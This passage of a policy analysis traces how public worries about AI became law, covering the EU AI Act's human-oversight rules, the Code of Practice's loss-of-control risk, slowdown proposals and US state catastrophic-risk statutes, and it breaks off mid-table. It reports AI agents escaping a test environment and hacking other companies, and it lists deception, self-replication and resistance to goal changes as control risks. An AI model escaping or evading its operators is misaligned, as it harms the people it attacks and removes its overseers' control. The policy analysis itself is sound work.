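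Ethics still became a major topic in Congress's tweets about AI, rising from almost nothing to about half of them over the three years, while its share of the public's tweets about AI rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Coverage in the Times may have contributed, since members of Congress tweeted more about AI ethics when the paper covered it more, though the link was not quite statistically significant. Campaigners and academics may have had more influence, but Schiff did not measure theirs separately.

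"The public" in this study means people who used the hashtag #AI. They were an unusual group, since someone who tweets about AI every week may well work in the industry. About 19% of the group's tweets concerned innovation and 5% ethics, while Pew's random sample, asked about risks, most often raised the erosion of human abilities.

The result may not hold today. The data end almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, when most people had little direct experience of AI, and by June 2026 over half of Americans were more concerned than excited about it. The study had no separate frame for the fear that AI will escape control or cause a catastrophe, though Schiff notes that an AI safety frame has since become popular. Members of Congress may also have been unusually open to the public on AI because their parties had not yet taken positions. Schiff cites an earlier study of 100 policy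 topics, which found that the general public did not lead Congress, while politically attentive groups, including each party's supporters, had a modest influence. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from a research centre at New York University, reports a similar pattern among state legislators, who respond to both constituents and national politicians, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans. If AI now works like other issues, the worries of each party's activists probably matter more than those of the average voter.

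### A story or a fact sheet

Researchers can get stronger evidence of cause by deciding at random what lawmakers read. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each of the six versions of the email contained a story, expert information or, as a control, basic background on the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics. The stories included the growing rivalry between the United States and China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty facial recognition match. Every email invited the office to a webinar on AI for state legislators, and the researchers counted link clicks, registrations and attendance.

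Emails with expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email, and emails with stories raised it by 34%. The researchers were surprised that the two did about equally well, since governments usually respond to a technical subject by hiring experts and setting up task forces. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economics, whichever party the legislator belonged to. Offices in states with little experience of AI legislation responded more, but so did offices in professional legislatures with more staff and resources, which means the legislatures that most needed the information were not always the ones that used it.

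These are relative increases, and cold emails to politicians seldom get much response. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that when two of the same researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 legislators that December, 129 offices answered, or just under 2%. Filling in a survey takes more effort than clicking a link, but the low response suggests that a 34% rise may have meant fairly few extra offices. The think tank also asked legislators only for a little of their time, whereas voting for a law can mean offending a company or spending public money.

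Even so, the experiment helps in interpreting the Twitter study. State legislators, at least, gave ethics as much attention as economics when an organisation presented it with a story or a fact sheet. People tweeting about bias did not give members of Congress such ready-made material. The Williams story also had a named victim and a police force to blame, which on Stone's account makes a good causal story. The researchers did not compare it with a story that had no culprit, so the experiment can't show whether blame mattered.

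Lawmakers' sense of public opinion also depends on who contacts them. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) surveyed senior congressional aides, though not about AI. Eighty percent called constituents' opinions extremely or very important to the advice they gave, but most had only a limited idea of what those opinions were. Staff also tended to see letters from businesses as more representative of constituents than letters from ordinary constituents, so an office that tries to follow the public can end up following the companies that write to it.

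### Four parliaments after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was about as close as any event has come to drawing attention to AI everywhere at once. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly, using language-processing software and close reading. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after the release, and concerns about ethics and regulation drove most of the rise.

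The parliaments still talked about different things. American members emphasised defence, Singaporeans focused on economic innovation and workers' skills, and Europeans stressed ethical governance. The Swiss said relatively little, mostly about regulation. A single product launch seems to have increased debate everywhere, while each country's existing priorities shaped much of the content.

In the United States, those priorities don't match what voters tell pollsters. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, competing with China ranked well below keeping AI under human control. The comparison is rough because the poll came two years after the last of the speeches, but framing AI as a competition was already becoming more common in congressional tweets before 2020, without any sign that the public led the change. Procedure may be part of the reason, since Congress passes a defence authorisation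 bill every year and members can add AI measures to it, knowing it will almost certainly pass.

Speeches are also a poor guide to whether a law will follow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, so the later surge of attention cannot have put the law on the agenda, though it could have influenced the negotiations. Congress also had a surge of attention but has passed no general law on AI.

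### Which states write bills

American states have been far busier, and the differences between them make it easier to look for causes. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 state bills on AI. This is a narrow selection, since Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* puts the total for 2025 alone at over 1,000. The researchers used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome, instead of estimating the separate effect of each condition. Their conditions were the age of the population, income, poverty, the governor's party and how the state votes.

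States with Democratic-leaning voters and younger populations tended to introduce many AI bills, as did high-income states with Democratic governors. New York, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington fit both descriptions. Few bills came from states with Republican-leaning voters, states with older and poorer populations, or states with older populations and Republican governors. Denford and colleagues attribute the low numbers to a lack of money and staff in some states and a dislike of regulation in others.

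Sorting fifty states by five conditions cannot show much about causes, and the smaller groups look unreliable. Virginia, for instance, is listed both among states with a Republican governor and among states with a Democratic one. The general pattern still fits other evidence.

None of the five conditions measures how worried a state's residents are about AI. Majorities in both parties told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, so a lack of worry alone is unlikely to explain the small number of bills in Republican states. Legislators there may share the public's worry but distrust regulation as a remedy.

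From 2019 to 2022, states considered about 150 AI bills, and both parties often supported them. Jacobson and colleagues studied this period by surveying legislators and following AI regulations through the legislatures of Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Idaho is in the conservative group where Denford and colleagues later found little activity. Jacobson and colleagues attribute the early cooperation partly to what they call *subsystem shopping*. AI did not yet belong to any one field of policy, so advocates could attach it to a field where the parties were not already fighting. This resembles Baumgartner and Jones's search for a friendlier venue, except that the bill stays in the same legislature and only its subject changes.

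Cooperation between the parties became harder as AI became tied to issues on which they had fixed positions, lobbying became more coordinated, and legislators moved from task forces to binding rules. Jacobson and colleagues studied only regulations that had passed, so their cases can show how a bill attracted support from both parties but not how often the same approach failed.

The evidence on lobbying is thinner than the evidence on party and income. More coordinated lobbying has been observed in a few cases, but there is no estimate of how much it changes a bill's chances. Influence is easier to trace through the wording of bills. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, has compared the text of AI bills to see how far model legislation, ready-made text that legislators can copy, has spread (ACLU, 2026). If several states introduce nearly the same bill, the idea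 probably did not come from their voters independently. Comparing text can show where a bill came from, but not why members voted for it.

### From bill to law

States adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, roughly one for every ten bills. The number of bills on a subject poorly predicts how many become law. In a snapshot from that year, Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* counted 29 bills on high-risk AI and automated decisions, two of which had become law, and 13 on employment, six of which had.

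The conditions that lead a state to introduce an AI bill may differ from those that lead it to pass one. Chinnu Parinandi and colleagues studied AI legislation up to 2022, using a database of proposed and adopted state policies. According to Jacobson and colleagues' summary, legislators' party and ideology played a growing role, but unemployment and inflation seemed to explain which laws passed, while one party's control of the whole state government did not. Denford and colleagues, by contrast, linked the introduction of bills to party and income. The findings could differ because the studies looked at different stages of lawmaking, or because they covered different years, since AI became more partisan after 2022. In an interview in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy*, Parinandi called the team's study already dated.

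Both sides have also tried to choose where AI policy is made. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to challenge state laws that stand in the way of American leadership in AI, and allowing the government to withhold some infrastructure funds from states that do not comply. After losing in Congress, opponents of the state laws turned to the executive branch and the courts, the kind of move Baumgartner and Jones described among critics of nuclear power.

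The administration's adviser David Sacks complained of fifty states going in fifty directions. *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo from the Institute for Family Studies, an American advocacy institute, reviews state AI laws enacted between 2023 and 2025 and concludes the opposite, that they express a growing public consensus in favour of inquiry, humanity, transparency, safety, security and accountability. The laws may well agree on a good deal, and polls do show wide support for safeguards. But the memo infers what people want from what legislatures passed, and about nine in ten of the bills introduced in 2025 did not pass that year. The six terms are also broad enough to cover almost any AI law, including one that only sets up a committee to study the subject.

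## What did the fear of losing control turn into?

"Human control" is as vague a phrase as any of those six. A large majority of Americans ask for it, but a legislator who wanted to satisfy them would have to guess what they were afraid of. Some people fear that no person will look at their case when they apply for a loan or a benefit. Others have read about AI agents breaking out of the computers they were supposed to stay on. Still others doubt that any government could now slow down the technology as a whole.

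Addressing one of these fears can leave the others untouched. For example, a country could ban the training of new models and still let existing ones decide welfare claims.

### A person who can press stop

The EU's main answer to the fear of AI making decisions unsupervised is Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight. It covers high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring and policing. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Riskier or more autonomous systems need more oversight. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, tell the deployer which ones to set up, or both.

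The central part of the European Commission's *Article 14* is a list of what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The table applies that list to software that ranks job applicants.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What that could mean in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Knowing that the software reads foreign diplomas badly, and noticing when the scores look odd |
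| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output | Remembering that a ranking on a screen looks more certain than it is |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 62 is a prediction, a percentile or a pass mark |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interviewing someone the software ranked last |
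| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar | Taking the software offline in the middle of a recruitment round |

Article 14 requires the provider to make these things possible only "as appropriate and proportionate". Each item covers what the overseer must be able to do, and none requires anyone to open a particular applicant's file. A recruiter who approves 300 rankings in an afternoon may be within Article 14, provided the software would have let her stop and think. The Act separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, which makes such hasty approval less likely but doesn't rule it out.

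Article 14 gives the applicant no role in human oversight. It also does not restore the option of dealing with a human instead of an AI system, which the Commission's experts recommended in 2019. An applicant who wants reasons for a refusal has to rely on the right to an explanation elsewhere in the Act.

Only the last paragraph of Article 14 requires a person to act before a decision takes effect. It concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The authorities most likely to use the technology are the police, border guards, and migration and asylum authorities, but EU or national law can exempt them from this requirement if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

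Article 14 rests on the assumption that overseers catch mistakes, and the experimental evidence for that is discouraging. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions, some of them wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced less than half the time.

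In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Working together helped when the people were better at the task than the software, and hurt when the software was better. The experiments mostly measured overall performance, so they are weaker evidence about the rare, serious errors that lawmakers presumably have in mind. Still, they suggest that oversight works best when the overseer knows more than the system, a condition that gets harder to meet every year.

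Inspectors will have to decide how much of this to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works in a given setting. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a junior caseworker would press it with people waiting and a manager who paid for the software. If authorities settle for checklists, which are much cheaper, companies will have little reason to do more than the checklists require.

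On the strength scale, Article 14 is a procedural duty, with something close to a hard limit on biometric matches. It addresses the original fear only modestly. Once the duties for the listed high-risk uses begin in December 2027, people whose cases fall under those uses will have an overseer who can intervene, which is probably less than most people mean when they say they want a human to decide.

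### Systems that escape their operators

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a sealed test environment, gone online and broken into the systems of at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A stop button is of limited use after an escape like this if the system is no longer running where its operator thinks it is.

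Lawmakers had considered this to some degree. Recital 73, which accompanies Article 14, recommends "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*). The article itself does not include this recommendation, and its list is written for a system that halts when someone tells it to.

The Act's separate rules on general-purpose AI models come closer. They add duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, providers of such models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The article does not mention control, but Recital 110 does, in a list of possible dangers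 that includes models copying themselves or training other models.

The fear of escape appears by name only in a recital of the Act. It became more definite in the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and completed in July 2025. The Code explains how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Its safety and security chapter defines *loss of control* as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible sources, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and models that build or improve other models. Engineers can test for most of these, unlike the broader aim of "keeping AI under human control".

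Loss of control is also one of four risks that providers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each risk, the provider estimates how likely and severe it is and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the process. Providers do this before each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run, according to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires their methods to be at least state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with simpler ones.

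The first draft of this list, from November 2024, had six entries instead of four. The two later removed were the automation of AI research, much of which survives in the definition of loss of control, and large-scale discrimination. In the final Code, discrimination belongs to a broader group of risks to health, safety, rights and society, which providers must consider when they look for systemic risks. After considering discrimination, a provider can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, but it cannot skip the assessment of loss of control.

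This result fits poorly with the idea that laws follow visible victims. Discrimination by software has had identifiable victims for years, while in 2025 the evidence for loss of control still came largely from laboratory tests. The drafters had a legal argument, because the Act ties systemic risk to the special capabilities of the most powerful models, and small, less capable models can discriminate too. Other parts of the Act, such as those on hiring and credit, deal with discrimination directly. The argument has some merit, but it is also an example of how a definition that lawmakers wrote for one purpose can later determine which concerns get priority.

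The drafts also lost some precision. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for providers of the most capable models but no key performance indicators, the measurable targets that would have let an outsider judge whether a provider was doing enough. It said not to expect any in the final version, which has ten commitments for these providers. Some of the reduction came from merging overlapping items, so the lower count alone is weak evidence of lost precision. The missing indicators matter more because each provider writes its own criteria for which risks are acceptable.

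The Code has two more limits. The first is that it is voluntary, as the chairs of the drafting group stress in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55, but it can propose its own way of doing so. The second is that the Act's duties apply to models that companies supply in the EU. Recital 97 excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that an experimental model fits that description, unless the model has affected outsiders, for example by hacking them.

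The fear of escape has therefore become a procedural duty. On paper, that duty covers the largest commercial models well, better than one might expect for such a speculative-sounding worry. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers, up to the same maximum as for breaches of the chatbot rule, and to have a model restricted or withdrawn. (Some American state laws on frontier AI also mention models that evade their developers' control.) But before release, when an escape may be hardest to notice from outside, nearly everything depends on the developer's own assessment.

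### Three demands for a brake

No law yet addresses the fear that nobody can slow AI down. There are many demands, some much easier to draft as legislation than others.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. Over 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and the right.

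The letter "Pacing the Frontier", of July 2026, came from inside the industry, and its signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that AI research might soon run largely by itself, and faster than people could understand or control the results. They also argued that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing down. The Decoder noted that the letter did not demand a slowdown, and that people who disagreed about whether to slow down could all sign it.

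The most detailed proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It outlines a federal law with five parts. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A critical response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), quotes most of the five parts at length.

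The remaining part is a speed limit. A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to help improve later models for a set period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the period substantially. Amodei wants to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build better successors, which then build better ones, with less and less human involvement. During the wait, researchers could keep using the previous model.

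| Element of an ask | Statement on Superintelligence | "Pacing the Frontier" | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined harm | Superintelligence that people cannot build safely or control | Capabilities that outrun people's ability to understand or control them | Unacceptable risk to the public, and AI that builds its successors without human involvement |
| Responsible party | Nobody in particular | The US government | Companies that develop frontier models |
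| Trigger | Any development of superintelligence | None | Training or internal use of a new frontier model, and for the wait, "significantly greater capabilities" |
| Required act | Refrain, until scientists broadly agree and the public supports it | Support an international effort to build tools | Assess, submit to testing, admit evaluators, and wait |
| Enforcer | None | None | An agency that can lengthen the wait, and a government that can block a model |

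The demand for a ban would get the top grade for strength if it passed, and its required act is clear, but its trigger is hard to apply. A developer training a large model does not know whether the result will outperform everyone at everything, and an inspector knows even less. The statement also leaves open who would certify that scientists agree. A drafter could instead ban something measurable, such as training runs above a certain size, but that would be a different demand, and some of the 50,000 signatories might not have signed it.

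Amodei gives a drafter nearly everything needed to write a law, except a way to measure "significantly greater". But he asks for much less than a halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. His company took a different tone in June, when Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios. The two positions are compatible, since a person can want such a mechanism and hope never to use it fully. But the demands get weaker as they become easier to enforce, from stopping altogether to waiting two or three months.

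### Too little, or a favour to the industry?

Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports most of the outline but thinks it would gain very little time. In the project's model, a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that a law covering every small improvement is in force by January 2027. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, and nobody has yet observed the process they model. Whatever the length of the delay, a fixed wait postpones each step without requiring anyone to solve the safety problem first.

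Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if China was determined to race on, and then as slowly as possible. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Much of their disagreement about law comes from disagreeing about how hard the technical problem is, which cannot be settled by how a law is drafted.

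Some legislators who have already passed AI laws seem to share part of Lifland's worry. In a September 2026 letter released by the New York State Assembly (2026), the main sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI urged the leading developers to coordinate. They wrote that joint efforts to slow frontier AI development were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe".

Other critics distrust the AI companies calling for rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios column. Regulatory capture is when an industry gains influence over its regulator and uses it for its own benefit, for instance by asking for rules that established companies can afford to follow and newcomers cannot. The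 suspicion extends beyond the right. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The charge has some merit. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than a rival starting from nothing. The company had also gone public less than two weeks before the essay appeared. Its own voluntary version of the speed limit is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lifland's model estimates that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities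 by two or three days.

But a company seeking regulatory capture would normally ask for something in return, and Amodei doesn't ask for the two most obvious things. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants a federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with it. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points, although he often criticises Anthropic and considers its safety standards woefully inadequate. Industry lobbyists have spent much of the past two years trying to get rid of state AI laws, so this is a real concession. It is evidence against the crude charge of capture, but not against the milder charge that companies find it easiest to recommend the rules they already follow.

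Sacks's alternative is product liability without an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability makes companies pay after something has gone wrong. That may be enough for faulty loan software, and it spares the government from having to judge models in advance. But it is a poor fit for the fear of losing control for good, because people who have that fear do not expect to be able to sue afterwards. Sacks might reply that the fear is exaggerated. In September he told CBS News that it was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, CBS News, 2026).

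Amodei's outline is less than a week old and has changed no law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a cool reception outside Anthropic. The reasons must be mostly political, because other developers' leaders have asked for limits too. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did so on the same day. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so there will soon be a worried public, a half-drafted remedy and a change of power at the same time. Kingdon called this combination a policy window, and this one is visible in advance. If Congress passes something like the outline, it will be a good example in support of institutional filtering, though the best-drafted proposal also came from one of the richest interests.

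So far, the fear that society can no longer stop AI has at most been named in a strategy. The closest legal power is the EU's ability to have a single model withdrawn from its market, which would leave the developer free to train another.

### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

Competition between countries is the standard reason for not slowing down, so an agreement between the United States and China would matter more than most statutes. The two governments have talked about human control several times in 2026. During his visit to the White House in September, President Xi urged that AI remain "under human control" while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). But the leaders agreed on a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Amodei writes that the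 White House fact sheet on the results includes a hotline for reporting incidents.

They met again in Shenzhen in November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi repeated the call for human control and for cooperation on safety, while Trump told the meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither leader had mentioned this agreement in his speech. Bessent added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

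AsiaOne and Faisal both cite Bessent's CNBC interview as the source for the agreement, and a remark in an interview binds neither government. China's official account includes a broader statement that the two countries should always keep AI under human control, but the statement doesn't define control or require anyone to do anything. Earlier, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower and firmer understanding that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its published account of the meeting.

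Bessent's wording would leave a good deal open even if the two governments signed it. "Major" could exclude a single drone strike. People can also be involved without being in control, as the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were in every decision. European law does not fill the gap, because the AI Act exempts systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So far, a soldier who wants a human being to decide whether a machine may fire at her has only what Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in a television interview.

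## What did the fear of catastrophe turn into?

In a Quinnipiac poll, nearly three-quarters of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about threats to human survival. The European Union addresses such dangers through its rules for the most capable models and the voluntary Code of Practice. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risk since 2025, after California's governor vetoed a much tougher bill. Legislators therefore responded to the same demand four times in under three years, which makes it fairly easy to see what they gave up.

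### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, passed the state Assembly in August 2024 by 41 votes to 9. It would have required companies to take "reasonable care" to prevent their most powerful models from causing severe harm, such as mass casualties (Fortune, 2024).

*Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as the California Legislature passed it, required much more than paperwork. Before training a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely, including every copy the developer controlled. The developer also had to write a safety protocol and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. It could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to check whether customers planned to train such a model.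 The ban on release would have earned the top grade for strength, although the developer would have been the first to judge which risks were unreasonable.

Legislators had already softened the bill by then. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an early draft relied on a "positive safety determination", meaning that a developer could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, which is close to proving a negative. A later draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee the rules. The final bill instead had a nine-member board with a smaller role. In July 2024, Anthropic had asked legislators to drop the new agency and to punish companies mainly after harm had occurred, and the August amendments did much of both.

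Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it focused "only on the most expensive and large-scale models" and could give the public a false sense of security. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

### What was left in SB 53

Newsom then asked for a report from a group of academics and policy experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the group's near-term priorities as transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener built SB 53 around those priorities, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

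The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and reserves most of its duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore keeps the focus on large models that Newsom had objected to a year earlier. The duties changed far more than the scope, so SB 1047's duties probably mattered more to the veto than his message suggests.

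The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists what Wiener cut in the last weeks "to address opposition concerns":

- Independent audits, which would have started in 2030, disappeared.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Some kinds of safety incident became reportable only if they had actually caused harm.
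- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, so an outside tester does not have it.
- Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. They send confidential summaries to the state instead.

The committee doesn't link each cut to a particular lobbyist. The registered opponents included the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. These last three asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty and for no special whistleblower rules, but got neither in the final law.

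The shutdown requirement disappeared in two steps. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down. A 2025 draft of SB 53 only required them to disclose whether they could, as an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out. SB 53 as enacted doesn't mention shutdown.

### New York gives up a ban, Illinois brings back an audit

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The original bill would have barred developers from releasing models they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, summarises critical harm as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damages. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

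Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating a rewrite, which the legislature passed in 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), text from California's law replaced much of the original. The rewrite dropped the ban on release and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Hochul asked for the changes, but it is harder to document how far she was responding to companies.

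New York did keep its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The New York Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay its running costs. Unlike California's law, it has no whistleblower section.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill as a significant step beyond the other two because it requires a yearly independent audit. Wiener had deleted roughly the same requirement ten months earlier to placate opponents. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, only five senators voted against it, and the House passed it unanimously.

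The table compares the vetoed bill with the three laws as enacted.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Harm | Mass casualties, or in some cases $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident | Same as California | Same as California |
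| Who is covered | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models over 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duties | Be able to shut down, write and follow a safety protocol, do not release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model | Same as California, plus registration | Same as California, plus registration |
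| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30%, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
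| Liability | Attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages | Only the attorney general can seek fines, but employees can sue over retaliation | Attorney general seeks the fines above, and the new office can penalise companies that fail to register; no private suits under the act | Attorney general seeks the fines above, and the state emergency agency can charge $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information; no private suits under the act |

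None of the three laws creates a new way for victims of a catastrophe to claim compensation. They leave existing liability law as it was.

### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53's definition has several parts, and a danger must meet all of them. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database of AI laws, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's handling of a model will contribute materially to the harm in the table. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

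1. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

Here is how four imagined disasters fare.

| Disaster | Enough deaths or damage? | Single incident? | Listed conduct? | Covered? |
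|---|---|---|---|---|
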